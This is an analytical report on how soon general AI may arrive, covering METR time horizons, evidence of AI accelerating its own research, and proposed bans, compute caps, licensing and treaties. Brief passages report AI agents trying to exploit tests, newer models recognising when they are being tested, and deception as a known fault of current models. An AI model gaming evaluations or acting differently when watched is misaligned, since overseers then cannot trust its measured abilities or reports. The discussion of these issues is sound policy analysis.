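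Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (roughly, "Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype") that the mathematical results companies announced over the summer were less original than they looked. This is a fair warning about press releases, but it has less force against a proof that a computer has checked line by line. Even then, mathematicians still need to work out how much of the reasoning is new.

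The survey also asked only about scaling up the methods of early 2025. Since then, developers have relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The model learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from text. Brookings notes that David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, had called for AI to learn mainly from such results. So the 76% may have been right that scaling alone would not be enough, but general AI could still arrive soon.

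The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects that general intelligence requires the ability to feel, which language models lack. Even if she is right, that doesn't affect the argument about obsolescence, because a machine doesn't need to feel anything to do an accountant's job.

LeCun and Marcus make a stronger case when they describe what is missing. Forrester's analysts think Astra learns only within a single session. An employee who forgot everything each evening would never become a senior colleague, however brilliant she was. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for much professional work. These gaps are real, and closing them may take new ideas. But they don't justify forecasting that general AI is several decades away, since nobody knows how hard those ideas are to find, and researchers have repeatedly underestimated how far modest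 additions to existing methods would go.

### Do tests overstate what AI can do?

A horizon at 50% success overstates how useful a model would be at work, since few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of his tasks. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, and Claude Opus 4.6's was only about 70 minutes, compared with about 12 hours at 50%.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks even the stricter figure is far too generous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the charts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own researchers' use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate already allows for researchers who gave the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons that people infer from the models' ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long,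 respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how METR counts hours. It times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and Naam notes that someone who knows the code well might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours could therefore take one hour for an employee who knows the code. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained, which probably comes from the messiness of real work. Test tasks have complete instructions and a clear right answer, which automatic scoring requires.

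AI agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

AI models do worst on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.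 Two papers and one panel of judges are small samples, but the findings are consistent with each other and with OpenAI's data.

A model can also score well by exploiting the test, as some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to do. Models are getting better at recognising tests, too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that its newest model shows more signs of this than Astra did. In *AI #197*, he says the new model seems cleverer than its predecessor but is less useful in several ways.

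So today's models are much less useful than their headline scores suggest. But whether general AI is near depends more on how quickly their usefulness is growing, and the evidence on that is mixed. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46%, and from 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks to 35%. The length of task they could complete at least 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

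Naam looks at 80% success instead, and finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. *AI 2027* is an influential 2025 account of how AI might automate its own development within a few years. The two findings are compatible, because agents may have become much more likely to finish a long task occasionally while remaining unreliable on short ones. A business that can't tolerate mistakes will notice only the unreliability. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different work as the agents improved. If the researchers chose harder work, the figures understate the progress.

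If useful ability grows as fast as test scores do, it would soon reach the level today's scores suggest, even if those scores greatly exaggerate it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (2^5 = 32), which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam sees this, which is why he relies so heavily on his claim that the gap is widening. He could be right, but a few months of data from one company is limited evidence.

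### Does slow adoption mean slow change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have written a great deal about exaggerated claims for AI, offer the best-known case for expecting gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. A laboratory can produce a new method in months, but a company may take years to turn it into a reliable product, and customers may take decades to reorganise their work around it.

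Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for the slow spread of AI is electricity. Early factory owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when firms gave each machine its own motor and changed the factory's layout. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

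Surveys of businesses are consistent with this. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by about 2031. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Hanania argues in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology are right to trust market indicators of this kind over charts of AI capability.

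However, Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Revenue can grow much faster than the number of customers when existing customers use AI far more heavily. Counts of firms using AI miss this growth because they treat a bank that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has handed its programming over to AI.

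The comparison with electricity may also stop applying if general AI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents all involve technologies that people had to work out how to use. A firm has to redesign its work around a tool that does a fifth of someone's job, but if a machine could do the whole job, the firm could take it on much as it takes on a remote worker, with instructions, a login and a deadline. Law, liability and customers' trust would still slow adoption, especially in medicine and transport.

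Slow adoption is a good reason to expect human work to keep its value for longer than test scores would suggest, and the employment figures so far are consistent with that. But it is not a reason to think that general AI is far away, because AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI. They use the newest models first and most heavily, so any speedup of AI research by AI would happen there. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices the company charges outside customers. That was up 62% from September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day.

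### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, is the main reason some people expect general AI within a year or two. If better models speed up research, the next models arrive sooner and speed it up further. If the first large advance took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of advances would fit within 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + ...). But if each advance is also harder to find than the last, faster research may only keep progress steady.

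Sceptics have several reasons to expect the second outcome. Research involves more than writing code. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter points out that if a researcher spends half her time on work that AI can't do, even instant coding can at most double what she finishes. People also still supply most of the ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, though some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed certain solutions together with AI.

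The same article also provides some evidence against an explosion. OpenAI estimates the recent rate of progress at 16.4 ECI points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Meanwhile, the amount of work agents did for each OpenAI researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days per day. Progress seems to have sped up only modestly, at most, despite this elevenfold increase in machine labour. This comparison may understate the effect of agents, because some of the benefit may not have reached finished models yet and Epoch's period already includes some help from AI.

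The most important evidence against these doubts comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is based on 11 weeks that METR staff spent at the company between August and October, interviewing employees and studying internal data. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. These estimates imply that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7).

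That is a bigger effect than it may sound. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and computing, so that its speed is the square root of their product. If computing stayed the same, a company would need 2.9 times as much labour to go 1.7 times as fast (1.7² ≈ 2.9).

METR lists several reasons to be cautious about its estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the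 economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle these disputes, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, as saying that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Cotra, who finds the results alarming, made much the same point when she called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

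Employees' own estimates are even less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic staff, in informal polls, estimated they were about 12 times as productive as normal with the company's best internal model. If the square-root rule were right, that would make progress about three and a half times as fast, which is more than METR thought likely. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It had been just as critical in May, when Anthropic used a staff survey to support a more reassuring conclusion. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much about risk.

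Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the figure may overstate Claude's share of the progress because Claude probably took over the easiest tasks first. But an increase this large in six months is hard to explain as measurement error.

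GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model meets that threshold if it has roughly the same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The claim that AI makes no measurable difference to the speed of AI research was reasonable a year ago but is harder to defend now. AI is probably speeding up work at Anthropic by a meaningful amount, although the true effect could be much smaller than METR's central estimate. Whether the speed will keep increasing is very uncertain. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident about this. Amodei, who has seen evidence that the public hasn't, wrote at the end of November that AI can't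 yet build its own successor without human help but may be able to in the near future (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

### What forecasters are predicting

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

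Several methods gave results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because a number of them start from METR's estimate for Anthropic and would all fail if that estimate were wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is not complacent, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

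The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, is at the slow end of the forecasts. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition of AGI is AI that outperforms a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. People often quote that date without the condition, but the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

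Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, and the companies themselves fall between these. The volunteers forecast two kinds of general AI. The weaker kind must pass a few set tests, including a school exam and an old video game. The stronger kind must also pass a long conversation test and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Inc. Russia, Legg recently raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. He was presumably referring to his minimal grade of AGI.

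| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | No deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | None; this is a target | March 2028 |
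| Legg | AGI, probably the minimal grade | None stated | 65% by 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | AI that passes a few set tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | AI that passes harder tests, including robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work | Arrival before 2100 | 2050 |

Definitions explain much of this spread. The same website gives dates four years apart because one of its questions involves a robot. Legg's definition of AGI requires only that it match most people, while the institute's panel was asked about machines that beat the best professionals in many fields at a reasonable price, so an expert could consistently agree with both forecasts. Other predictions are too vague to disagree with. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI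 2027" without specifying what would count as AGI.

But different definitions don't explain why the AI Futures Project and the panel disagree. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard to build as the panel's AGI, and probably harder. Yet the project's members think it is about as likely by the end of 2027 as the panel's median expert thinks AGI is by 2050. Timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered months before Astra and METR's report. The rest seems to be a disagreement about whether AI will keep speeding up its own development. If it does, many of the remaining problems could be solved in quick succession. Otherwise, people will have to solve them one at a time, which could plausibly take until 2050.

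A few people in influential positions are more alarmed than anyone in the table. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, told an audience in November that there was a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among researchers who worry about such risks.

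### Forecasts that have already failed

Events of the past two years have counted against the sceptics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Marcus dismissed a prediction of this kind by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy".

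People who took AI seriously also underestimated it. Todd forecast in 2025 that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by December, but within two months she thought this was much too conservative. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

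One forecast of a slowdown has not yet been confirmed or ruled out. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. In November, METR still found the same rate, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months.

Optimists have been wrong too, usually by expecting things too early. Brookings notes that in 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Todd found that when heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18. *AI 2027* set its forecast for the largest AI company's earnings too low, at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65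 billion. But Naam estimates that it overstated the length of research tasks AI could handle in real work by a factor of more than 100.

The scenario's forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. In his version of their model, the acceleration that METR reported three months later had less than a 4% chance of happening. One heavily redacted report about one company can move expert forecasts by a year or more, so nobody should treat any of these dates as precise.

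Todd and most other forecasters were badly wrong about what AI would be able to do, but they were right about its effect on the wider economy. They expected that by now it would have no large effect on employment or GDP and would make little difference to most people's working lives. This combination is roughly what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

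## How would a ban or a hard limit work?

General AI might arrive within a few years, so a government that wants to forbid it would soon have to decide what to forbid and how to tell whether someone is building it. The best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, does little to settle either point. Published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, it calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry.

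The statement is short, which is partly why people who disagree about most other things could sign it. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would stop a company that carried on regardless. It also describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and nobody could confirm that a system met that description until it had been built.

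Aguirre had published a more practical scheme seven months earlier in *Keep the Future Human*. He would limit computing power, the one ingredient of advanced AI that is hard to hide.

### Counting and capping computing power

The chips that train advanced AI are easier to control than software, which can be copied for free and sent across borders instantly. The chips are scarce and expensive, and very few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre therefore thinks a government could enforce a limit with the cooperation of a handful of large companies, without monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

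Developers would first have to count their computing in a standard way, using the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, as the unit. They would report every model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that speed, at which they would take 10^7 seconds, or about four months, to perform 10^25 operations. Companies could start with honest quarterly estimates. Later, the chips themselves would certify the totals cryptographically.

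Aguirre's count covers more than the final training run. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation, and he would add the large model's training to the small model's total. Otherwise a company could evade the rules by passing a forbidden model's abilities to a smaller one. But he leaves out trial models that people examine and discard, so a company could use ten times the permitted computation on experiments and then apply what it learned to train one model just below the limit.

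He would then set two caps. The total computation behind any output of an AI model, nearly all of it normally training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s. The speed cap is meant to stop a system from thinking too quickly for people to follow, but it would still allow the speed of 100 human brains, even by the highest figure Restrepo uses for the brain. It is also unclear whether the cap would apply to each copy of a model separately. If it did, a company could run thousands of copies and sell enough machine labour to replace a whole profession.

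Aguirre would introduce the caps in stages:

1. The US government asks every company that is based in America, does business there or uses American chips to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP. It encourages other countries to do the same, and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, companies register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Large clusters of chips need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.
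3. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate a treaty and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members restrict exports of the best chips to countries that stay out.
4. The chips report directly to the agency, which can lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can prove their systems safe.

### How quickly a fixed cap wears out

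When Aguirre proposed the training cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no existing model had used that much. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or half the cap. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, they double in about five months (log 2 ÷ log 5 = 0.43 years), so the trend would have crossed the cap around December 2025.

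Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that such growth can't last much longer, because investors are uncertain about returns and larger projects take longer to complete. But slower growth hardly changes the result, since even at threefold growth a year, compute doubles in less than eight months. A government that adopted Aguirre's number today might therefore have to decide what to do about models that are already on sale.

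Better algorithms are a more serious problem for the cap, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If they need only a third as much each year, then after two years a model trained with 10^27 FLOP can do what once took nine times as much. The table shows how the same rate would affect the cap over a longer period.

| Years after the cap begins | What 10^27 FLOP can achieve, in terms of the original algorithms | Cap needed to hold ability at its original level |
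|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 4.1 × 10^24 |

A fixed cap on computing would therefore slow the growth of AI's abilities but not stop it. Without the cap, computing would grow fivefold and algorithms would improve threefold each year, for a combined 15-fold annual gain. With it, only the threefold improvement from algorithms would remain. After two years, the total gain would be 9-fold instead of 225-fold, but a developer who waited long enough could still build anything the cap was supposed to prevent.

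Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and admits that if the most capable systems improved as quickly, a fixed limit "would not be a useful one for very long". An international agency could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters under the rules. Chips are also getting about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance. If both trends continued for five years, an ability that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $1.7 million. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so a scheme that relied on a few large companies would no longer be enough.

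A cap might also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need computing to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) catalogued 36 improvements used to train the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing went into inventing each one. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about wages.) Among the improvements that took significant computing, the amount required doubled each year. But many took very little, and even a limit of eight H100 chips would have allowed about half of the 36. He concludes that caps on computing alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

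His sample consists of ideas found when computing was plentiful, and researchers with less of it might have chosen different problems or missed some of the connections between them. Even with this caveat, the finding leaves supporters of a hard limit with two options: restrict research as well as training, or use the delay from a cap to put other rules in place.

### Liability, licences and legal tools

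Aguirre mostly takes the second option. His caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he accepts that they would probably not prevent general AI unless they were much lower. For general AI, he relies on liability and licences that depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Under ordinary fault-based liability, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that somebody was careless, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the system works. Aguirre would make developers of systems that are strong in all three properties strictly liable, so the victim would only have to prove that the system caused the harm. Courts already apply this standard to people who use explosives or keep wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies. If a bankrupt developer's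 model caused $10 million of damage, for example, the company that hosted it might have to pay all of it. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and judges could order dangerous work to stop before it caused harm.

A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow (limited to a fixed set of tasks), passive (hardly able to act without a person) or demonstrably safe. For a small model, an estimate that its computing was below a tenth of the caps would be enough. Using computing as evidence in this way would depart little from existing law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a rough measure of risk even where no statute sets a threshold.

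Liability has the advantage of speed, because a legislature can pass it without first writing detailed technical standards. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond the point of bankruptcy a larger disaster doesn't deter it any further. Liability also does nothing for people who lose their livelihoods. A translator whose clients switch to a machine has suffered a real loss, but the law doesn't normally treat competition as an injury. Aguirre himself thinks that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and that licences must eventually take over. He would grade them like this:

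| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
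| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. For the most dangerous permitted systems, Aguirre wants a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure, as in aviation. Nobody can currently supply such an estimate for a large AI model, so this requirement would probably amount to a ban on general AI until the science improved.

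Aguirre calls the AI that would still be allowed "Tool AI". It would include self-driving cars, programs such as AlphaFold that predict the shapes of proteins, modest personal assistants, and very knowledgeable systems that answer questions but don't act. Engineers could also combine several limited systems in ways people could follow. He thinks we would lose "surprisingly little", because a biologist with excellent tools can do most of what we might want from a machine biologist.

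The boundary is harder to maintain than these examples suggest. A programmer can make a question-answering system act by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers. Aguirre's rules cover this case by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, but that puts many more systems in the strictest class. He also concedes that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others.

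GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person a working week, and would probably count as strong in all three properties. Claude might too, although Alpöge used it for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in much the way Aguirre recommends, as a tool in the hands of an expert. Keeping to Tool AI might therefore mean giving up some systems that people now use at work, whereas when Aguirre wrote in March 2025 it would mainly have meant giving up systems that didn't exist yet.

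### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. In March, Sanders had introduced a cruder bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

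The new bill would outlaw any AI system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' press release, the first covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and the second covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

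Sanders and Casar had changed the wording of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* during September. In a summary from the beginning of the month, the bill covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned general AI outright. The later version lets developers build systems that match human performance, but not systems that exceed it in most fields.

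It also matters which humans the law compares AI with. Today's best models arguably exceed an average adult in a great many fields, but they don't exceed the leading specialists in most. The choice of comparison could determine whether the ban applies to products already on the market, and a court would have to make that choice unless regulators did so first. The second definition has a different weakness, because a regulator can't safely test whether a system could overthrow the government. The regulator would have to infer this from more limited experiments, and companies would dispute the inference.

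The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10^25. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. The bill sets no deadline for either step, so a president could prolong the pause by being slow to appoint officials.

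After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Taken literally, that could outlaw many current models, since deception is a known fault that Chen and colleagues tried to correct. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The scope of the ban would depend largely on which reading the department adopted.

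Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, presumably forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also say they are only holding companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. But a company could keep such a promise and still build superintelligence once it believed it had adequate safeguards, which the bill would never allow.

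Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. But Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Common Dreams (2026) reported that Casar was still promoting the bill on 30 November, when Amodei published his own proposals for legislation. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

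### A treaty to stop training and research

An American law would not bind developers in other countries, so the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. MIRI's governance team has drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. Members would stop advancing dangerous AI but keep today's safe applications.

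The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and developers would have to report runs above 10^22. The limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. It's far below the compute used to train GPT-4, so nobody could legally train a new model at the scale companies were using in 2023.

Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP would be as useful in about six years as 10^27 is now (log 1,000 ÷ log 3 = 6.3). The agreement would therefore forbid work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make violations harder to detect, such as methods of training large models on scattered chips. This would help stop better algorithms from undermining a fixed cap, but it has a serious drawback, because governments would be telling mathematicians and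 programmers not to pursue certain ideas, including some with harmless uses.

Because the members wouldn't trust one another, much of the draft is about verification. Governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was doing. Members could also demand inspections of sites they suspected.

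Countries outside the agreement could not buy the chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with increasingly severe measures, up to sabotage and military attacks on its data centres. This threat would be much more credible against a small country than against one with nuclear weapons, which is one reason the draft depends on both the United States and China joining.

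Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement in November 2025 and believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that progress in AI could make it less effective, and acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

### Plan A and caps on research

The AI Futures Project, whose AI timelines are among the shortest in the field, recommends a long delay instead of a halt. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what its members think governments should do, which they call Plan A. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026), published the same day as the scenario, 9 July, summarised its argument that people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready.

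The project's members would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than the size of each model. This cap would cover the experiments that Aguirre's accounting leaves out. A company could still run its existing models for paying customers on as many chips as it liked.

Such a cap would slow progress more as AI took over research. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of METR's estimate, that the speed of progress is the square root of research labour times computing. If people do all the research and a government cuts their computing to a quarter, progress falls to half its former speed (√(1 × ¼) = ½). If AI agents do all the research, the cut also reduces the labour to a quarter, because the agents run on that computing, and progress falls to a quarter of its former speed (√(¼ × ¼) = ¼). The real relationship is surely more complicated, but this explains why people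 who expect AI to automate its own development think research computing is the right thing to limit.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States. It suggests starting with a simpler one, a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models. More precise limits would follow as regulators learned how to apply them.

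Lifland, a member of the project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious. The United States would then negotiate either Plan A or the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, which he calls Plan S. If China was determined to race whatever America offered, he would have American companies resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

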